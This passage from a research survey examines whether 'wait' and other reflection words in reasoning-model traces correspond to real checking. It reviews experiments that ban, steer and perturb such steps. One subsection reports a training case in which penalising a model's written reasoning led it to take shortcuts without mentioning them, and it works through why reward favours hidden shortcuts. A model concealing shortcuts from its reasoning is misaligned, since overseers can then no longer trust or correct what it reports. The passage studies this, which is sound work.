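d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested whether shifts indicate that the model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty using entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Shifts were more common in high-entropy traces for crosswords and Rush Hour, but less common in those for mathematics. In mathematics, traces with shifts were less accurate than those without at both high and low entropy, although prompting the smallest model to reconsider raised its accuracy.

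They also looked for "aha moments" using a stricter definition. A problem qualified at a given stage of training if earlier versions of the model had nearly always failed it and had rarely shifted, and if traces with a shift now did better on it than the model's traces overall. With the thresholds they selected, at most 0.57% of the combinations of mathematics problem and training stage qualified. Some of these may be due to chance, since each combination had only eight traces. In one published case, the only trace with a shift was also the only correct one.

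Their results for DeepSeek-R1 itself deserve less weight. The main text gives a shift rate of at most 0.25% on MATH-500, while the appendix gives about 5%. R1 also got only about 54% of its answers right, although a later version scored 98% on the same set in the study by Kang and colleagues. The prompt or the scoring may have lowered R1's measured accuracy.

### Long traces

Length is still a confound among attempts at the same problem. Longer traces contain more of every word, so if the longer attempts are more often wrong, a raw marker count will predict errors even when the model reflects at the same rate in all of them.

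Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They sampled 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 questions from US mathematics competitions and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Llama 4 Maverick labelled each piece of a trace as progress, if later steps rely on what it produces, or as review, if it checks, restates or rewinds earlier material. Its labels agreed with human labels about 90% of the time, and most of its errors were labelling review as progress. The review ratio is the share of a trace's characters in review passages, so a longer trace doesn't automatically score higher.

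To control for difficulty, the researchers subtracted each question's average over its 16 attempts from the value for each attempt. They then correlated xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ with yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ over all attempts, where xᵢⱼ is the review ratio of attempt *j* at question *i*, yᵢⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the bars mark question averages. If a question raises the review ratio by the same amount in every attempt, the subtraction removes that increase. They left out questions that a model always or never solved.

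For most models, correct answers tended to have shorter traces and lower review ratios. This pattern was clearest on hard mathematics questions, while on easier ones some DeepSeek models did better with more review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematics answers, however, were more often correct when it reviewed more, so a higher review ratio can predict success for one model and failure for another.

Even dividing by length does not establish the direction of causation, because a model that has made an error may need more review to look for it, which lengthens the trace. Feng and colleagues also scored whether each review passage named a concrete trigger, such as a mismatch between two results, gave only a generic reason, or gave none, but this score had no consistent relationship with accuracy across models. *FoE* (2026) proposes a more demanding measure, in which a stronger model lists the steps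 needed to repair an error and a judge counts how many of them the model being tested completes, in order and unprompted.

### Abandoned branches

Feng and colleagues found a better predictor in the structure of the trace. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a graph of steps and mark the steps that belonged to failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps marked this way. It correlated negatively and significantly with accuracy in all ten models, for both mathematics and science, including the Claude model that did better with more review. Only attempts that the model abandoned count as failed, so a trace with no failed steps can still end in a wrong answer.

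They then tested whether the failed-step fraction could be used to pick correct answers. For each question in AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, they sampled 64 traces and kept the one with the lowest fraction. On AIME, this raised accuracy by roughly 5–13 points over a random choice. Choosing by length or review ratio usually helped less. With the Qwen models on another set of competition questions, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the lowest review ratio reduced accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the questions in training. Because the selection test chooses among finished traces without changing them, it shows only that the failed-step fraction predicts accuracy, though they describe it as causal evidence.

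In a second experiment, the researchers took 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut each one off after a failed branch, and let the model continue with the branch either kept or deleted. For DeepSeek-R1, deleting the first failed branch raised the rate of correct answers from 20.9% to 29.4%, and deleting the last one raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. The gains for gpt-oss-120b were 8 and 11 percentage points. Replacing the branch with a short summary also helped, but less.

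Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt biases later reasoning, even after the model has backtracked. That is plausible, but their choice of traces could explain part of the gain from deleting failed branches. Every trace had ended in a wrong answer, so its later parts were more likely to contain whatever caused the error, and deleting a branch also returns the model to an earlier point. This explanation fits their results, in which R1 recovered about twice as often from the first failed branch as from the last when the branches were left in place. A fair control would delete an equally long stretch of successful steps from the same traces.

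These results all compare traces from the same model. When Feng and colleagues compared the averages of ten models, they found no consistent pattern, because some models check a great deal as a matter of style without losing accuracy. How much different models reflect therefore can't be used to rank how well they reason.

### Counts and later learning

The best evidence for counts concerns what a model can learn. Gandhi and colleagues trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the Countdown number puzzle with identical reinforcement learning. Both started at a similarly low level, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. A judge counted four behaviours, including verification and backtracking, and Qwen had shown all four much more often than Llama before training.

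Qwen and Llama may differ in other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed the behaviours directly. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular behaviours. When the traces included backtracking, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. Its accuracy stayed at roughly 30–35% when the examples had an empty chain of thought or meaningless filler as long as the reasoning traces, so longer output did not cause the improvement. Examples that showed the behaviours but reached wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones.

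The effect also appeared without examples from the puzzle. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that were rich in the four behaviours, had a model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama again performed about as well as Qwen. It improved little after training on the same amount of mathematics with few of the behaviours.

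This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled which behaviours the model learned, but it comes from two small models and one puzzle. It also doesn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the procedure. A trace that rejects one combination of numbers and tries another contains the language of backtracking and demonstrates a search, and Llama may have learned the search. Qwen later moved to implicit checking, which suggests that the wording was not essential.

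The training experiments in *First Try Matters* support a similar conclusion. Kang and colleagues took traces that reached the correct answer many times, cut them at the first through sixth candidate answers, and trained two standard models on each version with the same total number of tokens. With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on six-answer traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on one-answer traces, although the one-answer set covered twice as many questions. Almost all of the gain (3.75 points) came from more accurate first answers, and later reflections contributed 0.3 points.

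Kang and colleagues also varied the share of training questions whose trace included a reflection that corrected a wrong answer, from 0% to 100%. Accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points, and the models became no better at repairing a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more reflection help because they show several ways of solving the same problem. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two models they examined before and after it. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

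## What happens when the words are removed, added or penalised

A correlation between a marker and accuracy doesn't show that the marker affects accuracy. Researchers can test for an effect by stopping a model from writing "wait", inserting the word where the model had not written it, or training a model on traces that lack it. If the word starts useful checks, a model that cannot write it should make more mistakes.

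### Banning the words

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced NoWait, a method that bans reflection words. They built their list of words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on AIME 2025. Its seventeen entries include "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "double-check" and "verify", but also everyday words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any". During generation, they lowered the scores of all tokens containing these words so much that the model almost never picked one. They manually exempted accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

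The table shows percentage accuracy without and with the ban, then the change in the number of tokens. AMC 2023 is a US school competition that is easier than AIME.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−28%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |

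Accuracy rose about as often as it fell, and most of the changes are too small to interpret. With five runs on 30 AIME problems, a change of two percentage points is three attempts out of 150. Some of the gains may come from the length limit, because Wang and colleagues counted a trace as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before it finished, and shorter traces reach that limit less often.

The models still checked their work under the ban. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B normally derived essentially the same result five times, with remarks such as "let me check again". With the words banned, it discarded a false root after factoring, substituted its solution into both original equations, and finished. A count of the banned words would be close to zero for this trace, although it contains two real checks.

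Other models lost more accuracy under the ban. Kimi-VL, which reasons about images, wrote 60% fewer tokens on a set of visual questions called EMMA-mini, and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. The smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They had learned to reason by distillation, which means imitating the output of a stronger model, whereas Qwen3-32B had learned through reinforcement learning.

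Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend more on the reflection words than models trained with reinforcement learning do, but the distilled models in their comparison were also smaller. The banned words also included "but" and "any", which models need for much besides reflection.

### Removing only the idle checks

A narrower intervention, on "wait" alone, did much less damage to distilled models. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove only self-affirming reflections, which confirm what the model has already worked out. They sampled answers to 500 mathematics problems from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used a larger language model to find these reflections. Its labels were 80.6% accurate on a hand-labelled test set.

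The first word of a self-affirming reflection tended to have a lower probability than that of other reflections. To investigate this, Liu and colleagues made the model continue from each of its eight most likely next words. In their examples of self-affirming reflections, some continuations checked the work and others went on with the solution. In their example of another kind of reflection, all eight continuations checked the work, so blocking "wait" there would change how the check begins but would not prevent it.

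Liu and colleagues therefore set the probability of "wait" to zero wherever it fell below a threshold. At the threshold they selected for each of five models, the traces were 8.4–18.7% shorter, and average accuracy on four mathematics sets changed by no more than 0.7 points. Even a threshold of 0.9, which blocks "wait" unless the model gives it a probability of at least 0.9, lowered the accuracy of the three distilled models by only about 1 point each. This suggests that the other sixteen entries on the NoWait list caused much of the accuracy loss in the distilled Qwen3 models. But Liu and colleagues used different distilled models and did not test them on AIME 2025, where the losses were greatest.

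Much of the reduction in trace length probably came from removing reflections that were not self-affirming. According to Liu and colleagues' analysis, a threshold of 0.3 or less removes mainly self-affirming reflections, but a threshold of 0.3 shortened the traces by only 0.6–6.5%. The larger reductions required thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, which also block "wait" at the start of other reflections.

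*Self-Verification Dilemma* divides reflections into rethinks, which change the strategy, and rechecks, which test a result the model already has. GPT-5 classified roughly 40–58% of the reflections in Qwen3-8B's traces as rechecks, with a larger share on AMC and MATH-500 than on the harder AIME sets. About 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. The larger share of rechecks on easier problems helps explain why reflection counts don't reliably rise with difficulty.

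The researchers then tried to suppress rechecks while leaving rethinks alone. They used a small classifier to detect sentences that start a recheck. Under full suppression, the software followed every such sentence with a statement like "This result does not require further checking". Under selective suppression, it retrieved the 30 most similar rechecks from a store of 10,000 earlier ones, which GPT-5 had labelled as necessary or unnecessary. It inserted the statement only if more than 80% of those 30 were labelled unnecessary.

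| Model | Full: accuracy (points) | Full: tokens | Selective: accuracy (points) | Selective: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.39 | −11.4% | +0.48 | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.45 | −11.0% | −0.88 | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.70 | −12.7% | +0.57 | −8.9% |

These are averages over five mathematics sets. The largest saving from selective suppression on any one set was 16.8%. The 20.3% figure in the abstract is for full suppression.

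Full suppression lowered accuracy even though few rechecks correct anything, so those few seem to matter. Part of the loss may also come from the inserted statement that the model should not check a result, even though the result could be wrong. A count of rechecks weights a correction the same as the tenth confirmation of a result, so two models with equal counts could benefit very differently from their checks.

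The wording of the inserted statement also affected what the model did next. After "No need to check", the model sometimes wrote another "wait" and started checking again, occasionally in a loop. Saying that the result was settled and telling the model to move to the next step prevented this more reliably. Such words can influence the text that follows, even if a model can often do without them.

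### Adding a cue

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that spontaneous changes of strategy in mathematics were associated with lower accuracy. They also triggered reconsideration deliberately. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each question, then queried it again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

Across 320,000 pairs of mathematics answers, accuracy rose from 32.2% on the first pass to 40.6% on the second. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 correct answers wrong. On crossword clues, accuracy rose by only 0.45 percentage points, with 5,380 answers corrected and 5,004 made wrong.

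In mathematics, the second pass corrected about two answers for every one it spoiled. But the first pass had produced about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so there were more answers to correct than to spoil. The last two columns of this table therefore give corrections as a share of wrong first answers, and spoiled answers as a share of right ones.

| Model (mathematics) | Accuracy, first → second pass | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
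|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% → 40.6% | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% → 61.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% → 40.0% | 21.8% | 37.1% |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at almost the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Llama did this at a much higher rate, and the cue made it worse. Only Qwen2.5-7B corrected wrong answers at a clearly higher rate than it changed right ones to wrong, on a sample of 14,176 pairs. This gain doesn't show that the model recognised its mistakes, because a fresh attempt with a better prompt would also correct some answers and get others wrong.

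Either the cue or the second attempt could have caused the gain. Random variation between attempts cannot explain a rise of 8.4 points over so many pairs, because answering the same prompt twice, independently, would have changed many individual answers but left average accuracy at about 32.2%. The remaining explanations depend on whether the second query contained the first answer. If it did, the model had earlier work to build on and a new allowance of 750 tokens, and might have improved without any cue. If it did not, the model had nothing to reconsider, and the cue worked only as a different prompt.

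The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it compares a first pass without a cue to a second pass with one. A suitable control would be a second pass with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the cue. Even then, it would be unclear which part of the cue helped, since the cue combines an expression of doubt with an instruction to think step by step.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried three other cues on the small model, but each one again combined doubt with an instruction to work carefully or systematically. With every cue, the second answer was more likely to be right if the model had been more uncertain on the first pass, after adjusting for the problem and for whether the first answer was right. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5. The researchers infer that the benefit depends on uncertainty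 more than on the particular phrase. In the larger models, however, they found no clear relationship for Qwen2.5-7B and a negative one for Llama.

### Steering reflection through hidden states

Instead of inserting a word, one can alter the hidden states that normally precede it. Zhu and colleagues collected the states at the tokens just before "wait", often a full stop, and averaged them. They did the same for matching tokens that the model did not follow with a reflection in the next 100 tokens. The difference between the two averages is a vector *v*. During generation, they replaced each hidden state *h* at a chosen layer with

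ĥ = h + α⟨h, v⟩v

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far *h* already points along *v*, and α sets the strength. Reflection becomes more frequent when α is positive and rarer when it is negative.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues used budget forcing, which appends "wait" when a model is about to finish early. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The two DeepSeek models are distilled from R1, and the other three are not reasoning models.

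| Model | Unchanged | "Wait" appended | Steered up | Steered down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 84.1 (4,755) | 85.5 (10,122) | 87.4 (9,458) | 83.2 (3,716) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 92.7 (3,585) | 93.1 (7,111) | 93.5 (8,959) | 91.2 (2,439) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5 (1,515) | 29.6 (3,993) | 36.9 (1,836) | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 (1,294) | 46.0 (3,986) | 56.8 (2,671) | – |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.0 (1,613) | 40.1 (3,771) | 57.7 (2,887) | – |

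Appending "wait" made the output about twice as long or longer, while accuracy changed by between −3.9 and +2.1 points. Steering the hidden states raised accuracy by up to 13.7 points and used fewer tokens in four of the five models. Zhu and colleagues found that *v* has little similarity to the model's vector for the word "wait". The state that tends to come before the word evidently does more than make the word likely.

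It is less clear that the extra accuracy comes from reflection. The three non-reasoning models gained the most, and steering also made their answers longer. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would score 25%, the unsteered Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 5.7% and the smaller DeepSeek model 14.0%. Scores that low suggest that many answers were incomplete or in a form the scoring program could not read. If the same happened on MATH-500, steering could have raised accuracy partly by getting models to finish their answers properly. A comparison with a vector that lengthens answers without adding reviews would help separate these effects.

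### Training on altered traces

Even if a model can answer without the words, it might still need them in its training examples. To test this, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard model, on 4,618 correct traces from a preview version of QwQ-32B. They then repeated the training with altered versions of the traces and averaged each trained model's scores over four sets of mathematics problems.

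| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 56.7% |
| Intact | 66.3% |
| Same number of traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

The model kept about two thirds of the benefit of training when the traces had no reasoning keywords. The true effect of removing the keywords may be even smaller, because the scores are noisy. Removing 20% of the keywords lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, more than removing all of them did, and removing half lowered it by only 0.4 points.

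Shuffling the steps, however, eliminated the benefit. Shuffling moves whole steps, so the trace keeps every "wait" and every check that fits within one step. A keyword count is therefore the same for the intact traces, which raised accuracy by 9.6 points, and the shuffled ones, which did not raise it. The shuffled traces lack the connection between a step and what came before, such as a correction that follows the error it corrects.

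A reasoning trace can still switch from one approach to another after keywords such as "wait" are deleted, and a model trained on the trace can learn from that switch. This agrees with the Countdown experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, in which Qwen continued to search effectively after it had stopped commenting on its failures.

### Reasoning with few words or none

Models can often solve problems without the markers, but on hard mathematics they need the rest of the reasoning text. When Wang and colleagues banned only the reflection words, Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 81.3% normally. When they instead used a prompt telling it to skip its reasoning, it scored 25.3%, although its developers had also trained it to answer this way. It still wrote 2,511 tokens on average with this prompt, compared with 12,720 normally.

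On other questions, a model can reach an answer without writing any reasoning that leads to it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, QvQ-72B watched a video of a woman experimenting with a pendulum and was asked how its energy would change, ignoring friction, after she added an item. Normally the model used 2,119 tokens going through the options before it chose "keep same". Under the ban it wrote 445 tokens and chose the same option. Wang and colleagues call the shorter trace more direct, but their published excerpt only describes what the woman does and never mentions energy. The model may have worked out the answer internally, or guessed it from the question.

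The filler-token experiments provide firmer evidence. Brauer and colleagues found the intermediate values of a multi-step calculation in the hidden states at meaningless dots, which contain no verbal markers to count. The effect is too limited to suggest that a reasoning model could replace thousands of written tokens with dots.

Some researchers build models to reason without words. Liu and colleagues describe work that replaces written tokens with the hidden states of the last layer. The model takes this state as its next input instead of a chosen token, and can repeat this several times before it writes an answer. Intermediate results can therefore return to the first layer without passing through a word, which is impossible with filler tokens. These models need special training, and Liu and colleagues warn that hiding part of the reasoning could create security risks. The hidden part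 also produces no text in which to count verbal markers.

### Penalising the words

Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it does. Google reported an accidental case in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. While penalising a model for taking shortcuts in one training run, Google's developers mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the text would have made the penalty appear to work. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

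Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a trace that mentions a shortcut loses 0.5. A model that solves the problem properly is right 60% of the time, while one that takes the shortcut is always right:

- Solving the problem properly earns 0.6 on average.
- Taking the shortcut and mentioning it earns 0.5.
- Taking the shortcut without mentioning it earns 1.

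Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut makes taking it openly less rewarding than doing the work properly, as the developers intended. But taking the shortcut without mentioning it earns the most reward, so reinforcement learning favours that. Developers can't tell from a fall in mentions whether the model has given up the shortcut or only stopped writing about it.

Rewarding a marker causes the opposite problem by encouraging the model to use it where the reasoning doesn't need it. If each written verification earned 0.1 points, the model could most easily collect them by rechecking results that are already certain, or by writing "let me check" and repeating the previous line. Any evidence from before this training that verification counts tracked real checks would no longer apply, because the model would have learned to write the words for the reward. This is an instance of Goodhart's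 law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

Developers can also change how often a model uses a marker word without rewarding or penalising the word directly. Liu and colleagues trained a small distilled model with a method that gives short correct answers a higher reward, and blocked low-probability uses of "wait" in about a quarter of the attempts it learned from. Compared with the original method, this reduced average length from 4,293 to 3,613 tokens and accuracy from 66.6% to 65.7%. Accuracy was still above the 63.2% the model had scored before either kind of training. Blocking the word in every attempt hardly shortened responses any further, but lowered accuracy to 62.3%.

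If a model trained like this writes "wait" less often than another model, the difference may come from training rather than from how much each model checks. To interpret a count, researchers need to know whether training put pressure on the length or wording of the reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a relatively simple case, because its reward depended only on the final answer and the tags around the reasoning.

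## Whether changing a written step changes the answer

Banning "wait" alters a model's vocabulary throughout a trace. To test whether the model uses the content of one particular step, researchers alter that step and see whether the answer changes. A step is load-bearing if its content causally affects the answer, and decorative if altering it barely changes the answer. A decorative step can still be correct and can contain any number of verification words.

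### Cutting chains short and planting mistakes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports early versions of this test on a 175-billion-parameter chat model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets, usually after three to six sentences of reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers used forced answering, cutting the chain of thought after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. If the answer after one sentence matches the answer after all of them, the later sentences did not change it.

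In another experiment, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the chat model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what share of the people have at least four. The correct answer was therefore 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the chat model evidently used the written number, because it worked out 6% and then picked 4.67% from the options.

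The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Its influence did not reliably predict how much it improved accuracy. The chain had its second-largest influence on LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning, but raised accuracy there by only 1 point. On HellaSwag, where the model has to complete a text, it lowered accuracy by almost 5 points.

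Lanham and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase the chains. Accuracy stayed similar, so the benefit of a chain did not seem to depend on its exact wording. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning than smaller ones did. These chains were far shorter than the traces of later reasoning models, which can contain over a hundred sentences. Most of those sentences have never been tested individually.

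### The True-Thinking Score

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for each step. The latest version of the paper applies it to eleven models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6.

They first record y*, the answer that the model gives after its complete trace. To score a step, they cut the trace right after it, append "The final result is", and read off the probability that the model assigns to y*. They do this four times, with the step intact or altered and with the earlier steps (the context) intact or altered. To alter a passage, they shift its numbers up or down by 1, 2 or 3. The four probabilities give two differences:

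- Necessity = P(y* | context intact, step intact) − P(y* | context intact, step altered)
- Sufficiency = P(y* | context altered, step intact) − P(y* | context altered, step altered)

Necessity is high if the model needs the step even when everything before it is correct. Sufficiency is high if the step can lead the model to y* even when the numbers before it are wrong. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the mean of the two absolute values:

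TTS = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The absolute values are there because a step can also influence the model by making y* less likely, for example if it contains a mistake that the model later corrects.

Suppose a trace derives the same total twice, and we score the second derivation. When the first derivation is intact, the probability of y* is 0.95 with the original second derivation and 0.94 with an altered one, so necessity is 0.01. When the first derivation is altered, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10, so sufficiency is 0.30. The score is ½ (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. A test of necessity alone would give 0.01 and would not show that the model can use the second derivation when the first is altered.

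On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps scored 0.005 or less. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% even for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. High scores are rare. When a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved AIME problems, the mean was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Low-scoring steps also appear between high-scoring ones, so discarding the end of a trace would not remove them all.

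Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were verifications. In one trace, the model had found that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10 inches, or about 4.14. It then wrote "Wait" and recalculated with more decimal places, again getting 4.14. Every step of the recalculation scored below 0.005. A keyword count would include this passage as reflection, and an LLM judge would probably count it as verification.

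To test whether the scores are useful in practice, Zhao and colleagues deleted steps and prompted Nemotron3-Super-120B with the rest. Accuracy on MATH dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps, but they could remove the lowest-scoring half with little loss. They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own traces, pruned the same way. Its accuracy on held-out MATH problems stayed at 88%, while the average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about two thirds of 732, so the reduction is one third.

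### Planted errors and difficulty

The True-Thinking Score depends on the answer the model gives immediately after a step. Jia and Mu instead planted an error a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace and let the model continue writing, so it could repair the error or build on it. They classified the outcomes as error propagation (a wrong answer), self-correction (a visible repair) or silent bypass (a right answer with no reaction to the error).

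The boundary between self-correction and bypass moved with the wording of the judge's prompt, but the two human annotators agreed on every case of error propagation. Jia and Mu therefore rest their main conclusion on that outcome. These are the results for 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT:

| Question set | Gemma's normal accuracy | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
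| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder a set was for Gemma, the more often an error planted in its written reasoning carried through to its answer. Jia and Mu conclude that the answer comes to depend on the written reasoning as a task approaches the limit of what the model can do.

The comparison is confounded because the edits differed too. On GSM8K, the experimenters changed numbers or arithmetic operators. On the other two sets, they inserted false statements, such as confidently asserting a wrong option or denying a premise. They therefore also inserted false statements into GSM8K traces and changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often the errors propagated.

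| Edit | GSM8K (easy) | Multistep arithmetic (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statements | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors propagated more often on hard arithmetic than on GSM8K, by 60.6 points when a number was edited and 12.1 points when a statement was edited. The type of edit made little difference on GSM8K but a difference of 45.9 points on hard arithmetic. In a regression Jia and Mu fitted to 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%.

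Those percentages understate how much the edit can matter. Number edits on multistep arithmetic make up only about 3% of the data, and they are the only edits in the regression's hardest level, so the regression attributes part of the edit's effect to difficulty. When Jia and Mu merged that level with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard, difficulty still accounted for 97.1%. Difficulty clearly matters across the data, but on a hard calculation the measured influence of a step depends heavily on how one alters it.

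Comparing subjects within MMLU best isolates the effect of difficulty, because they all have the same format and received the same five edits. Error propagation was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma normally got 93% of the questions right, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it normally got 36% right.

Error propagation probably varies less across the benchmarks than the first table suggests. In a random sample of 60 continuations, human annotators found it in 24% of those from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found it in 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

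A wrong answer after an edit also does not prove that the model used the planted error. A model near the limit of its ability may answer wrongly after any edit. To look for traces of the planted text, Jia and Mu measured how many of its new tokens reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, the figure was 37.6% after error propagation and 27.4% after silent bypass. On BIG-Bench Hard, it was 1.7% and 0.8%, which is weak evidence that the planted text caused the many wrong answers on that set. Rewording the same step without changing its meaning would be a useful control, since it would show how often the answer changes when no error has been planted.

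Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma and propagated errors more often on all three sets: 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 propagated errors much less often, at 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute this to its reasoning training. However, they edited the numbered steps that this model writes after its long thinking section. If that section stayed in the context, the model could have taken the correct values from there, so the low rates may be weak evidence of how it uses the thinking itself.

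The two methods also give different results about where the important steps are. Zhao and colleagues found higher scores for later steps on average, whereas Jia and Mu found that error propagation fell from 33.5% for early edits to 22.5% for late ones. This difference makes sense because a step has the most influence under forced answering when it is close to the result, while an early error has more steps in which to spread when the model continues writing.

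### Checks that find no error

Both methods test whether the answer changes, but a check that finds nothing wrong should leave it the same. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that no check took place.

A written step can have no effect on the answer in nearly every trace and still improve a model's accuracy overall. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, reaches a wrong first answer in 50 of them, and checks its answer every time. The checks correct 40 of the 50 errors and leave the answer unchanged in the other 960 traces. Removing the checks would then have no effect in 96% of traces, but it would lower accuracy from 99% to 95%.

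Some labels don't account for this. *Self-Verification Dilemma* instructs its judge to label "Plugging it back in, it works" as an unsuccessful repair because there was no error to repair. That label suits a method for saving tokens by finding steps the model can skip. But the label would be the same whether the model carried out the substitution correctly or only wrote the sentence.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) addresses the objection by examining 1,704 steps, drawn from 314 instances, that the researchers had classified as confabulated. The model's answer never changed during these steps, and in 90.1% of them the answer's probability moved by less than 0.001. The researchers argue that genuine verification would have produced at least some revisions, and conclude that the steps were empty continuation.

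Finding no revisions in 314 instances suggests that the true revision rate is below about 1% (by a common rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is 3/314). This is strong evidence against real checking only if many of the answers were wrong, because even a perfect check would almost never lead to a revision if nearly all were right. In the traces that Kang and colleagues studied, usually less than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. The informative cases are those where the model checks a wrong answer and keeps it.

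The sufficiency half of the True-Thinking Score partly addresses this objection because it places a correct check after incorrect numbers. If the model relies on the check, its answer should return to y*. Zhao and colleagues show one example where this happens and another where the model still gives a wrong answer, so the check did not help even though there was an error to catch.

But the model wrote that check while the earlier numbers were still correct. The experiment therefore tests only whether the model now relies on the check or on the altered lines before it, not the calculation it performed when writing the check. To test whether a model would notice an error, researchers have to plant the error before the model writes its check. Jia and Mu come closer to this. On GSM8K, Gemma recovered from 96.1% of the planted errors, but judges found a self-correction in only 1.6% of cases. A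 count of corrections in the text would miss almost all of these recoveries, whether the model noticed the error or calculated without the altered step.

### Steps that stand in for each other

Altering a step may also have no effect because another step contains the same information. If two lines of a trace both give a total of 210, the model can still use one when the other is changed. Suppose the probability of the correct answer stays at 0.98 when either line is altered alone, but falls to 0.20 when both are. Each line appears to contribute nothing when tested alone, although altering both lowers the probability by 0.78.

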